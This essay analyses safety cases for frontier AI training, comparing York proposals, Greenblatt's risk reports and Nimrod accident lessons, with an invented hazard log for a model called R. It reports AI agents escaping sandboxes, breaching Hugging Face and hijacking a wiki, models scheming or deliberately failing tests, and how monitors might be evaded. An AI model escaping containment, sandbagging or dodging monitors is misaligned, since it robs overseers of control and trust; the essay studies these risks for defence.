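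On 29 September, OpenAI published guidelines titled "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training". According to the Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, they cover three kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, containing it, and monitoring it. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to later use of the model by employees or customers. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and warned that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges as AI models become more capable. It was still working on a framework to codify the practices.

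By November OpenAI had gone further and introduced safety cases, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), which also requires a safety review before a model advances from one stage to the next. OpenAI says it learned from the attack not to rely solely on sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain a model, and that it now monitors all internal uses of its frontier models that involve tools.

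The incident therefore changed the safeguards more clearly than it changed any rule about safety cases, but the change in safeguards also affects the argument. A developer who accepts OpenAI's lesson from the incident can no longer argue that training is safe simply because the sandbox is secure. The safety case also needs a claim that monitors will notice an escape and that somebody will stop the model in time.

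OpenAI has some evidence for that additional claim. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company replayed the recorded attack through its new monitoring system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. If staff had followed the 30-minute rule, they would have paused the agents more than a day before the breach.

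This is encouraging, but OpenAI was testing the system on an attack its engineers already knew about. A later incident, in September, is better evidence. A model in training exploited a faulty network setting and reached the live internet. The monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. The incident also counts against the claim about containment, because it happened after OpenAI had spent weeks strengthening its sandboxes. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* reports that further tests of the research infrastructure then found previously unknown software vulnerabilities.

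A safety case that relies on both containment and monitoring also has to account for the chance that they fail together. If a model has a 2% chance of escaping and the monitors fail 10% of the time, the risk of an unnoticed escape is 0.2%, assuming the two failures are independent. But a model clever enough to escape may also be better at avoiding the monitors. If they miss half of all escapes, the risk is 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby similarly warn engineers not to assume that different safeguards fail independently.

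OpenAI has been less consistent about disclosing smaller incidents. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a disused German wiki in the spring, before the attack on Hugging Face. Company officials knew but did not disclose it, and OpenAI later said that the hijacking was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. That resemblance should have been more worrying than reassuring because, as at Ladbroke Grove, each repetition was further evidence that the existing controls did not work.

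In September OpenAI began publishing reports of unexpected behaviour by its models, including incidents that fall short of a security breach. In some of the first six, models used outside websites or software repositories to share information. These reports would be more useful if each named the claim in a safety case that the behaviour contradicted. OpenAI would then have to treat the incident as a defeater and answer it before relying on that claim again.

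## The University of York's criticism and alternative structures

OpenAI's guidelines cover part of a model's training, but not its later use. Most earlier AI proposals had the opposite gap, according to Feakins and colleagues, whose paper appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026. They mainly criticize AI researchers for using safety cases to justify releasing a finished model. The industries those researchers borrow from expect a through-life argument, which starts during design.

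### Careful decisions and passed tests

Feakins and colleagues argue that an aircraft engine is safe to use because engineers reduced the danger through many decisions during its development, and that bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument for its safety. AI safety cases, by contrast, they say, tend to present a model as safe because the developer could find nothing wrong with it at release. A through-life safety case would also cover earlier choices. For example, a developer might have to explain why it left information about weapons in the training data, or why it chose a design whose reasoning people can't follow.

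The criticism applies to Clymer and colleagues, who concentrate on a "deployment window", and to the cyber template, which supports only the decision to deploy. It is less fair to Buhl and colleagues, who want developers to start the safety case while planning a training run. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge this but find the discussion brief. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework also discusses safety cases during development, before release and afterwards, as Habli, Hawkins and colleagues report in *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025), another York paper. AI researchers had therefore considered the earlier stages but had said little about what evidence from them should look like.

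The engine comparison is limited because engineers can often calculate how a thicker blade will affect an engine's strength, while AI developers usually can't predict how a change in training will affect a model's behaviour. A careful decision during training is therefore good evidence of safety only if tests show that it worked. Habli and colleagues concede that designing for safety may be among the hardest objectives for frontier AI, given how companies develop the models.

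Evidence from development can still reveal differences that release tests miss. Suppose two models each refuse 99% of requests for help with a biological weapon. One developer removed the relevant information from the training data, while the other left it in and trained the model to refuse. A jailbreak of the second model would be far more dangerous.

Feakins and colleagues also object to Hilton and colleagues' proposal for a separate "pretraining safety case", because it would divide a process whose parts affect one another. This objection seems too strict, since both York papers divide their own arguments into parts. Division does little harm if each part lists its dependencies on the others. For example, a claim that monitors can read a model's reasoning depends on a decision during training to keep that reasoning readable.

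### Whether the industrial precedent still holds

The York paper correctly argues that the industrial precedent supports the AI proposals only if AI researchers carry over relevant techniques. Similarly, a hospital couldn't cite the success of surgical checklists to defend a form that nobody reads during surgery. But the argument doesn't rule out the AI proposals, because Feakins and colleagues also report that every article they surveyed draws on safety-critical methods or literature in some form, and that most of the work aims to use established notations.

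A weaker version is more plausible: the more of the method a proposal drops, the less support it gets from the industrial record. Applying this requires knowing which techniques make safety cases useful. A case written at release keeps most of the benefit if that benefit comes mainly from writing the argument down so that critics can challenge it, but loses most of it if the benefit comes from changing the design. Leveson's point about early design decisions favours the view that the benefit comes from changing the design, but research on safety cases is too limited to settle the matter.

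The York paper also compares AI practice with an ideal that industry itself does not always meet. The Nimrod's safety case came decades after the aircraft's design. Offshore safety cases now run to between 400 and 800 pages, according to the Hazards Forum, a British forum on industrial safety, and very few of the workers they should protect will ever read one. An AI developer who copied actual industrial practice would not necessarily get a through-life safety case.

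### What the paper takes from the Nimrod review

Feakins and colleagues cite the Nimrod review for the history of safety cases, for goal-based regulation and for the rule that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable, but they don't describe the accident. They draw most on its finding of paper safety, which they fear AI safety cases could repeat by confirming a conclusion the developer has already reached.

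Feakins and colleagues propose basing the safety case on systematic risk management. The developer identifies hazards, reduces the risks, records those that remain and uses the results as evidence. This is an argument change by the test set out earlier, because they present it as the way to avoid paper safety and it affects the evidence inside the case.

A more systematic process would not have been enough to fix the Nimrod safety case, which already had a hazard log and a multi-stage analysis. The false statement about fire suppression could still have been copied from one document to the next.

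The York paper omits several relevant shortcomings that Haddon-Cave listed. It gives no role to the system's operators. At an AI company, these would include the staff who read the monitors' alerts, and they would know whether they had time to investigate each one. The paper also doesn't warn against outsourcing or against auditors who check only the process. It mentions that safety cases can become long but doesn't treat this as a problem. Its largest omission is the danger of assuming from the start that the system is safe. Feakins and colleagues don't discuss confirmation bias or cite Leveson.

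### A safety case with three stages

Feakins and colleagues illustrate their approach with a GSN diagram whose top goal is that a frontier AI system "does not lead to catastrophic impact" in a stated setting, such as a public online service or part of a transport network. The argument then addresses a list of hazardous events, and the example develops two of them: deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' goals while secretly having others, and output that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

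For each event, the developer must show that it put sufficient controls in place at three stages. The table gives the main claims.

| Stage | Deceptive alignment | CBRN output |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Training by debate, or by supervising the model's reasoning steps, makes its stated reasoning more faithful | Filtering the training data limits what the model learns, and later training limits what it reveals |
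| Deployment | A second model oversees the first and limits deceptive behaviour | Written rules for the model limit dangerous output, and identity checks limit who can obtain it |
| Post-deployment | Monitoring detects unfaithful reasoning | Monitoring detects dangerous output |

Under each claim, the diagram has placeholders where the evidence would go. For data filtering, the evidence would be an "X% decrease" in harmful CBRN output compared with earlier models. Even a real number would not show that the filtering was sufficient. If an earlier model gave usable help for 2,000 of 10,000 hostile requests, a 90% decrease would still leave 200. The developer also needs to set a limit on harmful output and justify it.

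Most of the development evidence consists of test results, so the example is closer to the AI proposals than the comparison with engines suggests. It adds a requirement to connect each result to a decision the developer made.

The monitoring branch has the same gap that Feakins and colleagues criticised in the cyber template. In their own diagram, detecting bad behaviour directly supports the claim that post-deployment controls are sufficient, but nothing establishes that anyone will respond. The proposed monitor for deceptive reasoning also checks only a subset of users' prompts. If it checks 10% of them and detects 90% of the unfaithful reasoning in that subset, it will catch 9% overall.

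The diagram treats the list of hazards better than the safety case for M did. A marker shows that the list needs a separate argument that it is complete and relevant, but the example includes neither that argument nor any defeaters. Feakins and colleagues cite the 2011 version of the GSN standard, which predates the option of drawing defeaters.

The claim about each event is that its risk is "sufficiently controlled", which is close to the wording McDermid and Kelly advised. The top goal is still an absolute statement that the system does not lead to catastrophe. "The risks of catastrophe are controlled" would fit the lower claims better.

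The three stages are an argument change in that a developer who adopted them would have to make new claims. But Feakins and colleagues attribute through-life assurance to a military standard and general safety guidance, not to an accident, so any link with the Nimrod is indirect.

### Recording the remaining risk

In the York approach, a developer first tries to eliminate a hazard. If it can't, it makes the harm less likely or less severe, documents the residual risk, and asks a named risk owner to accept that risk or pay for more work. The example for CBRN goes as follows:

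1. The model learns about weapons from its training data, which is too large for the developer to remove the problem completely.
2. The developer trains the model on people's preferences so that it refuses dangerous requests. This method is imperfect.
3. The developer adds deliberative alignment, which trains the model to recall and reason about its safety rules before answering.

The risk owner may then accept that training on people's preferences has made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to tell users what they want to hear. This confuses sycophancy, which is a side effect of the control, with the residual risk, which is the chance that someone still gets help with a weapon. The owner has to decide about both.

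OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that deliberative alignment reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues use this as another example and suggest that a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. Whether this is acceptable depends on how people use the model. At a rate of 1%, a model that performs 100,000 tasks a day would scheme in 1,000 of them. The real rate could also be higher than the measured one if the model behaves better when it recognises a test.

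An earlier version of the paper raises a harder problem in a passage that the published version omits. Engineers usually calculate risk by multiplying probability by severity, and Feakins and colleagues observe that the severity of an existential catastrophe would seem to be infinite. They suggest that the "as low as reasonably practicable" principle eases this difficulty, but it doesn't. The principle lets an owner stop adding safety measures when they would cost far more than the improvement is worth. If the harm is infinite, every reduction in its probability is worth any finite cost, so the owner can never stop. A developer therefore needs either a finite estimate of the harm or a separate limit on its probability.

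Feakins and colleagues also recommend hazard logs, and think AI companies are well placed to keep them because they already publish evaluations and system cards (reports on a model's risks and safeguards). Unlike a system card, which describes a model at one time, a hazard log is used to track each hazard until somebody closes it. An entry for CBRN might list a newly discovered jailbreak, the filter meant to stop it, the person responsible, and the date by which that person must decide whether to restrict the model.

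The York diagram doesn't include the log. A developer could connect the two by adding a claim that every open hazard has an owner who has examined it and either accepted the risk or restricted the system.

### The BIG argument

The BIG argument places a model's safety inside a larger case about the system and society around it. The initials stand for balanced, integrated and grounded: safety is weighed against other values, joined to social and engineering questions, and based on established safety practice. Habli and colleagues divide it into four GSN modules:

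- The ethics argument is about who benefits from the system, who bears the risk, and whether people keep enough control over their own decisions.
- The system argument covers hazards in the setting where people use the AI, along with controls such as backups and human oversight.
- The purpose-specific model argument covers the data, training and testing of a model built for one job.
- The general-purpose model argument covers dangerous capabilities and safeguards in models such as large language models.

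The ethics module depends on one or more system modules, and each system module depends on arguments about the models in that system. This structure is meant to let a reader trace a possible injury to a person down to a requirement on a model.

An example from hospital medicine shows the benefit. Researchers trained a model to recommend drugs for sepsis, including vasopressors, which raise blood pressure. A sudden change in dose can seriously harm a patient, and the model recommended one in 35% of cases, compared with 3% for clinicians. The researchers therefore gave the model extra information about dose changes and added a penalty to its training:

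λ × max(|*V*| − 0.75, 0).

*V* is the change in dose, in micrograms per kilogram per minute, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero for a change of up to 0.75 and 0.5λ for a change of 1.25. After retraining, the model recommended sudden changes in 8% of cases.

This is good through-life practice, because a hazard led to a design change and a test measured the effect. The result is still more than twice the clinicians' rate, so the hospital would need another control, such as a doctor's approval for every large change. The technique is also hard to transfer to deceptive alignment. A dose is easy to measure, but a penalty on visible signs of deception could teach a model to hide them.

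The BIG argument goes further in its social claims than most AI safety cases do. Its ethics module rules out arrangements in which one group bears risk without benefiting. The developer of a model that might help someone start an epidemic would therefore have to consider people who never use the model. Habli and colleagues also point out that human oversight is weak if employees don't feel safe disagreeing with the AI.

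Habli and colleagues recommend studying how people really work before automating a task. In intensive care, the rules may require a written prescription, but in an emergency nurses sometimes give the drug before the doctor writes one. An AI system that insisted on the prescription could delay treatment. Assuming that nurses always follow the rule resembles the error about when the Nimrod's hot duct was in use. Asking the nurses or aircrew would correct both mistakes, although Habli and colleagues don't cite the Nimrod for this advice.

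For frontier models, the York researchers redraw Clymer and colleagues' four arguments in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). For each capability, the developer argues either that it cannot cause an unacceptable outcome or that controls reduce the risk. They treat trustworthy behaviour and advice from credible AI systems as kinds of control. The developer also has to define "unacceptable outcomes" and "credible AI advisors", which would help to avoid the ambiguity that reviewers found in DeepMind's safety case.

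Habli and colleagues say that a general-purpose model cannot cause harm by itself. In their example, a person would need both hostile intent and resources to use a model's advice about a biological threat. That is reasonable for a model that only answers questions, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without a hostile user. Habli and colleagues allow for this elsewhere, asking developers to ensure that models don't hide behaviour or undermine oversight in any setting.

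The paper mentions many accidents, including the Windscale and Piper Alpha disasters, the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire, which killed 72 people, and the death of Elaine Herzberg, whom an Uber self-driving car hit in 2018. It uses them to explain why industries adopted safety cases or why AI safety matters. It mentions the Nimrod crash once, to warn that safety cases become bureaucratic exercises without the right mindset, but none of its four modules requires evidence of that mindset. The paper only cites these lessons. Habli and colleagues cite Leveson's 2011 paper for its point about the lack of evidence that safety cases work, not for its point about confirmation bias.

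Several features of the BIG argument would change a developer's safety case, but they come from safety engineering and medical ethics. The part about frontier AI is the least developed. Most of the worked examples concern narrow systems, and Habli and colleagues say case studies are urgently needed.

### Companies that would not stop

Ryan Greenblatt doubts that AI companies will produce safety cases good enough for the most dangerous systems. If, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work, he gives them less than a 20% chance of making "high-assurance" cases, which might have to show that the total existential risk from a company is below 0.25%.

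His reasons include the difficulty of protecting models from the most capable states and of ruling out scheming. Even if the evidence about scheming were unusually reassuring, he might still put its probability at about 3%, and a company would then need another argument for a twelvefold reduction in risk. He thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that control measures could not achieve even a tenfold reduction, to 0.3%, without making the company uncompetitive.

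These estimates are Greenblatt's alone and depend on rapid progress. The York papers don't address them, and a through-life case would take more work than the cases he expects companies to fail to produce. His forecast is a good reason to decide in advance what a company must do when it can't complete its safety case.

In Redwood Research's *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases*, Greenblatt objects to the epistemic effects of safety cases because writing one makes researchers argue that a model is safe. He expects the effect to be worse at a company that would continue anyway, because its researchers would be under pressure to make it look good. He prefers a public risk report that collects the strongest evidence on both sides, including incidents, broken commitments, interviews with employees and questions nobody can answer. Outside experts would review the report and anything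 the company removed from it, and ideally would write it themselves.

Feakins and colleagues reply that a safety case should collect evidence about risk throughout development, and that Greenblatt is in effect repeating their own criticism of AI safety cases. They are right that the two approaches have much in common. But their reply describes a well-made safety case, while Greenblatt is predicting how people will behave at a company that intends to release the model regardless of the safety case. Collecting evidence throughout development doesn't remove the company's incentive to release the model, and their diagram still begins with the conclusion that the system will not lead to catastrophe.

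They also make his position sound more absolute than it is. The Redwood Research post accepts that developers should bear the burden of proof, and suggests they might include a safety case in the risk report for others to criticise. It also acknowledges the main danger of relying on risk reports alone, which is that readers may take a lack of compelling evidence of risk as permission to proceed. Combining the documents would address much of the dispute, because the risk report would record the open hazards and contrary evidence, and the safety case would have to explain why release was acceptable despite them.

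### When testing can stop

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call for developers to test each model with and without its safeguards. According to Feakins and colleagues, Bowen's group objects that a 1997 British military standard requires evaluators to confirm only "a single compelling safety case", after which "testing can stop".

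Feakins and colleagues call this a straw man, because safety engineers keep evaluating a system until its retirement. They are right about the principle, and Kelly had criticised shelf-ware on the same grounds. Their main evidence about the ministry is weaker because it is a 2024 code of practice for munitions, which can't show what the 1997 standard required.

The reply also leaves out part of the objection, which concerns what a developer tests as well as when it stops. Suppose a model can't help with a weapon even without safeguards, so its developer makes an inability argument and never measures how often the model refuses. The argument may be sound for that model, but if the next one has the dangerous ability and uses the same safeguards, the developer will have no record of whether they work. Bowen and colleagues therefore recommend testing refusals even on harmless models. They also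 found that companies rarely evaluated models both with and without safeguards, although OpenAI had done so for o1.

The York diagram addresses this better than the York reply does. A developer who followed it would need separate evidence about what the model learned and about the controls at deployment. Feakins and colleagues would only need to specify that the model's abilities be tested with its safeguards switched off.

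## Which lessons changed the proposals and which were left out

Feakins and colleagues criticize AI researchers for borrowing the term "safety case" while departing from the practices behind it. The researchers have also been selective with the lessons of accidents. The table shows the results of applying the three-level test to ten lessons in six documents. A lesson counts as present only if the document links it to an accident or to a critic such as Haddon-Cave or Leveson. Each recommendation counts once, under the lesson that best explains it. An asterisk means that the document recommends a similar practice for other reasons.

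| Lesson | Clymer and colleagues | Buhl and colleagues | Goemans and colleagues | Bloomfield and Rushby | Review of DeepMind's safety case | Feakins and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analyse hazards instead of trusting paperwork, tests or a clean record | Argument change | Cited only | Absent* | Argument change | Argument change | Argument change |
| Have someone look for reasons why the system is unsafe | Process change | Process change | Absent* | Absent* | Process change | Absent |
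| Use capable, independent reviewers | Absent* | Process change | Absent* | Absent* | Absent* | Absent |
| Keep the case up to date from design to retirement | Absent* | Absent* | Absent* | Cited only | Absent* | Absent* |
| Argue that risks are controlled, not that the system is safe | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent* |
| Take authorship away from the manufacturer | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
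| Involve front-line operators | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Keep documents short and in proportion to the risk | Absent | Absent* | Absent* | Absent* | Absent | Absent |
| Do not sign off a case while hazards are still open | Absent | Absent | Absent* | Absent* | Absent | Absent* |
| Audit the substance, not just the process | Absent* | Absent* | Absent* | Absent | Absent* | Absent |

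### Cells that could have a different mark

Hazard analysis counts here as a lesson that changed the argument in Clymer and colleagues' proposal, because they use Leveson's work on the limits of testing. A stricter reader could count the lesson as absent, since it does not come from a particular accident.

Buhl and colleagues suggest two process changes. They call a capable review body essential, but they mention a third-party "risk case" only as an example of how outsiders could help reduce confirmation bias, and they leave it out of their final recommendations.

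*Software certification: Is there a case against safety cases?* is cited for different purposes in two documents. Buhl and colleagues cite it among works that criticise safety cases for giving false assurance, so the criticism is marked "cited only". A month later, Goemans and colleagues, who include two of the same authors, cited it only as an example of industry use, so the lesson is marked "absent".

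Bloomfield and Rushby get "cited only" for upkeep because their advice on software updates would stand without its reference to CrowdStrike.

Feakins and colleagues' three-stage argument gets only an asterisk because they base it on a military standard and general guidance. "Absent" therefore describes what authors cite, not where an idea first came from.

### What the changes have in common

Four cells in the table record argument changes and four record process changes, though process changes would be in the minority if the optional risk case did not count. All four argument changes concern hazard analysis, the lesson that recurs most often. The search for reasons why a system is unsafe appears in three documents. Independent review and upkeep each appear once, and no document draws the last six lessons from an accident or a critic.

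Each process change adds reviewers who did not write the safety case, or strengthens their role. None of the six documents responds to an accident by changing who writes the developer's case or by consulting the people who run the system. This may be because none of them comes from an AI company. Outsiders can offer to review a company's safety case, but they have little influence over who reads its alerts.

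The cyber template by Goemans and colleagues has no accident lessons but seven asterisks, more than any other document, so counting citations is a poor way to judge how much protection a proposal offers. The asterisks don't measure quality either, since the template gets one for saying that a full safety case should deal with defeaters the template leaves open.

Adding more documents would not change these findings much. The BIG argument would add one "cited only" entry, for its warning about bureaucracy, and AISI's August 2024 announcement would add none.

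### Authorship by the manufacturer

Haddon-Cave told the Ministry of Defence to stop letting industry write its safety cases. In all six AI documents, the developer still writes them. Following his advice literally would require a regulator or customer to write the safety case for a model it did not build.

The best reason for leaving this lesson out is that developers know much more about their models than anyone else. Buhl and colleagues point out that AI expertise is concentrated in the companies, and that some of what their staff know would be hard to convey even if the law required them to share it. Another reason is that an AI company that runs a model on its own servers is both manufacturer and operator, whereas BAE Systems did most of the analysis for the Nimrod's safety case and the RAF flew the aircraft. A safety case written by the AI company's staff can therefore already be "home-grown"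 in Haddon-Cave's sense. I think the proposals are right to drop the lesson in that situation.

The lesson still applies when someone other than the developer operates the model. Suppose a hospital connects a model to its patient records. The hospital knows which staff will use it, how busy they are at night, and what happens when the records are wrong. If it relies on the developer's safety case, it repeats the ministry's mistake of accepting a description of its own operations from a company that does not run them. Buhl and colleagues suggest that developers share their safety cases with companies that build products on their models. Those companies should also write a case for their own setting.

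### Input from front-line operators

According to Haddon-Cave, Sir Clive Loader, the head of the RAF's Air Command, said that any review of the Nimrod safety case must involve air and ground crews because they know most about how the aircraft is flown and have the greatest personal interest in its safety.

At an AI company, the nearest equivalents are the engineers on call, the testers and the people who read alerts. Clymer and colleagues count the contractors who review flagged outputs as part of the system that a safety case should describe, but they don't suggest consulting them.

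A developer could object that a model has no operators before release, and that afterwards most of its users are members of the public, some of them hostile. Loader's second reason is also weaker for AI. Aircrew may die if they keep quiet about a fault, but a contractor who reads alerts faces no special danger and may lose work by complaining. The company would therefore need to collect this evidence anonymously or through someone outside the contractor's chain of command.

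His first reason still holds. The same staff have usually handled the previous model, so they can say before a release which alerts they ignore and which they can't investigate in time. Senior executives told the Ladbroke Grove inquiry that the value of their employees' input had surprised them. A few days of interviews would cost very little compared with training a model, so this omission is the hardest to defend.

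### Short and proportionate documents

Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be short, but a full one for an advanced model could run to hundreds of pages. The best argument for that length is that a general-purpose model can do many things, and reviewers need enough detail to repeat the tests. A summary could also leave out the weakest steps in the argument.

Buhl and colleagues recognise that when safety cases are long and technical, outsiders struggle to tell whether a regulator is reviewing them properly. They suggest that regulators publish their review guidance, explain individual decisions or submit to audits. This would help outsiders judge the regulator, but managers deciding on a release would still have to read hundreds of pages.

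After Ladbroke Grove, Lord Cullen offered a better solution, which was that a safety case need only point to the methods used and to where readers could find the details. An AI developer could write the main argument in ten pages and link each claim to a test report. Those pages would also have to list the unresolved problems. Otherwise, the developer could make the mistake Kelly described, claiming that every hazard is under control and referring the reader to the hazard log.

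The AI proposals do better at matching scrutiny to risk. Buhl and colleagues recommend safety cases for the highest-risk systems, and suggest that as the most advanced models improve, regulators could replace safety cases with precise rules for the models behind them. Developers releasing a familiar kind of model would then follow rules drawn from earlier safety cases, and reviewers could spend their time on new kinds.

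### Hazards still open at sign-off

In AI, the equivalent of an open hazard is an unanswered defeater, a failed test or an unexplained incident on the day of release. No proposal should require developers to close all of them, because researchers do not yet know how to settle some questions, such as whether a capable model is deliberately failing its tests. A strict ban on releasing models with open hazards would either block every release or encourage staff to mark open hazards as closed, and some might stop recording them altogether.

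A developer can have good reasons to leave a hazard open, but it should have to record that it has done so. Feakins and colleagues suggest having a risk owner and linking the hazard log to a tracking system that assigns the work on each unacceptable hazard. The Nimrod officials could have signed a document recording who had accepted each open hazard, including the fire risk in the dry bay, and why.

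### Audits of substance

The cyber template includes both kinds of audit. Goemans and colleagues accept governance audits as indirect evidence, including those under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. An auditor could complete one of these without reading any of the tests. But the template also gives independent reviewers the transcripts of individual test runs, so they can check whether the testers gave up too early.

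A company could reasonably ask for process audits because their results would probably be more predictable. Buhl and colleagues expect experts to disagree about what makes a safety case adequate, and to disagree more as models advance. Auditors would therefore be more likely to agree on whether a company followed its procedures than on whether its safety case is adequate.

Many substantive checks do not depend on unsettled science. An auditor can find out whether a filter is switched on, whether anyone read last week's alerts, and whether the tested model is the one on sale. A similarly simple check could have exposed the most serious false statement in the Nimrod safety case, which was about fire suppression in the dry bay.

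### One safety case in three versions

In 2024, AISI thought that arguments from capability tests were sufficient for existing models, at least for certain severe risks such as irreversible loss of human control. The following invented example starts from such an argument.

A company wants to release R, a general-purpose model, to the public through a website and to businesses that will connect it to their own software. Its hazard log has ten entries, and four are open.

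| Hazard | The company's evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1. R gives usable help with a biological weapon | Score of 31%; the danger threshold is 50% | Closed |
| 2. R helps a beginner break into a network | Score of 22%; the danger threshold is 40% | Closed |
| 3. R copies itself to an outside server | No success in 50 attempts | Closed |
| 4. A thief steals R's weights | Outside testers failed to get in | Closed |
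| 5. Users share a jailbreak | A filter blocks known jailbreaks | Closed |
| 6. R shows one customer's data to another | Tests of separate storage | Closed |
| 7. Customers add software that makes R more capable | None | Open |
| 8. Staff read alerts too late | None | Open |
| 9. R fails tests on purpose | Inconclusive tests | Open |
| 10. Hidden text on a web page makes R act against its user | A partial fix | Open |

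The top claim in version 1 is that R is safe to release because it crosses none of the company's capability thresholds. The safety case contains the evidence for the first three hazards and an explanation of how experts chose the thresholds.

A reviewer could catch a scoring mistake or a badly chosen threshold. But the hazard log is a separate document, so the reviewer would not learn that 40% of the hazards are open, the same share as in the Nimrod's case. Hazards 7 and 9 cast doubt on the scores that support the claim. Hazards 8 and 10 are unrelated to the thresholds, so they would remain even if every score were correct.

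In version 2, the company leaves its safety case as it is, but a regulator pays outside experts to write an adversarial risk case, which argues that R is dangerous. The experts get three weeks with the model and no access to the hazard log.

The experts connect R to a free program that lets it plan and carry out long tasks. Its score for breaking into networks rises from 22% to 43%, above the threshold. They also get past the jailbreak filter by splitting a forbidden request across several accounts. The reviewer can now see that the top claim is false for customers who add such a program, and that the company was wrong to close hazard 5.

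The experts don't discover the delay in reading alerts, because they can't see the queue. They suspect that R fails tests on purpose but can't show it. With only three days, they might have missed the first two problems as well, and the reviewer could have mistaken their lack of findings for evidence of safety.

**Version 3: named risks and their owners.** The top claim is now that the ten named risks are controlled for use through the company's website, except for those shown as open. The thresholds remain as evidence for the first three hazards. A single executive owns the whole case, and the first page contains this table:

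| Open hazard | Owner | Evidence from people who work with R or its predecessor | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7. Added software | Head of product | Support engineers say that a third of business customers use it | No business access until testers repeat the tests with it |
| 8. Late alerts | Head of operations | Four readers work seven hours a day; 400 daily alerts take six minutes each | Hire two more readers before release |
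| 9. Deliberate failure | Head of research | In 12 of 300 test runs, R wrote that it was probably in a test | None yet |
| 10. Hidden text | Head of security | Engineers on call handled three incidents last month | R must ask before it sends a message or buys anything |

The reviewer can see at once that nobody has made a decision about hazard 9. The company must find better evidence, delay the release, or have the head of research accept the risk in their own name.

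The reviewer can also check whether the other decisions are adequate. Reading the alerts takes 40 hours a day, but four readers have only 28, so they would leave 120 alerts unread every day. Six readers have 42 hours, just enough. If a new jailbreak doubled the number of alerts, six readers would fall behind too, and the reviewer could ask for a rule that limits access to R when that happens. The reviewer could not have checked any of this from the first two versions, because only the people reading the alerts knew how long each one took.

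Even in version 3, hazard 5 appears as closed because the company still believes that its filter works, so a reviewer who trusts the log would miss the trick with several accounts. The outside experts found the trick because they did not start from the company's list.

Using both changes would fix this. The experts' two findings should go into the log, where hazard 5 would reopen with an owner and a deadline. The experts should also get the log, but only after making their own list, so that the company's view of what matters does not limit their search.

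### Where the comparison with an aircraft fails

Goemans and colleagues think the broader literature on safety cases offers only a foundation and does not necessarily transfer well to frontier AI. Whether that justifies dropping a lesson depends on what the lesson is about. Lessons about the machine need a closer look, but lessons about people mostly carry over, because an adviser who signs a report without reading it is equally useless whether the report covers an aircraft or a language model.

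A reviewer could have inspected the Nimrod's dry bay and seen that it had no fire suppression, but nobody can reliably tell from a model's weights whether it could help with a weapon. Feakins and colleagues also expect that formal methods, which prove mathematically that software meets its specification, will be difficult to apply to such large and general systems. The advice to check the real system therefore applies fully to filters, permissions and alert queues, but developers have to rely largely on tests for the model itself.

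An aircraft also has a limited range of uses. Buhl and colleagues consider it virtually impossible to assess every risk from a general-purpose model individually. Demanding a complete hazard log might be reasonable for one compartment of an aircraft, but it would be unreasonable for R. The developer can instead make a claim about how well it searched for hazards, or limit the safety case to a particular application. A limited safety case is easier to review, but it is honest only if the company prevents other uses.

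Two of Haddon-Cave's twelve shortcomings concern safety cases for old equipment, in which writers searched through decades-old design papers and ignored wear. AI developers can drop both lessons in their original form, because a model's weights do not wear out and companies often replace models within a year or two. The danger after release is usually that a system becomes more capable. Clymer and colleagues note that better ways of using language models, such as having them write out their reasoning, have already produced substantial gains. Developers should therefore repeat their capability tests when such techniques appear, much as airlines inspect ageing aircraft.

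AI safeguards also face adversaries, which safeguards against leaking fuel do not. People search for jailbreaks, and a scheming model might search for ways past its monitors. This is a good reason to limit Haddon-Cave's principle that safety cases should be accessible. If the company published its hazard log for R, attackers would learn that its staff can't keep up with the alerts. It could publish a version without those details, as Buhl and colleagues suggest. However, Haddon-Cave was thinking of front-line staff, and the need to keep the log from attackers is no reason to hide it from the people who read the alerts.

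An operator can ground an aircraft when new evidence shows that it is dangerous. A company can likewise withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Once people have downloaded a model, updating its safety case can warn them and improve the next model, but the company cannot undo the release. Goemans and colleagues therefore say that a downloadable model may need a more comprehensive analysis of future risks. A developer planning to publish R's weights could not leave hazards 7 and 9 open and promise to monitor them, because it could not withdraw the model if monitoring revealed a danger.
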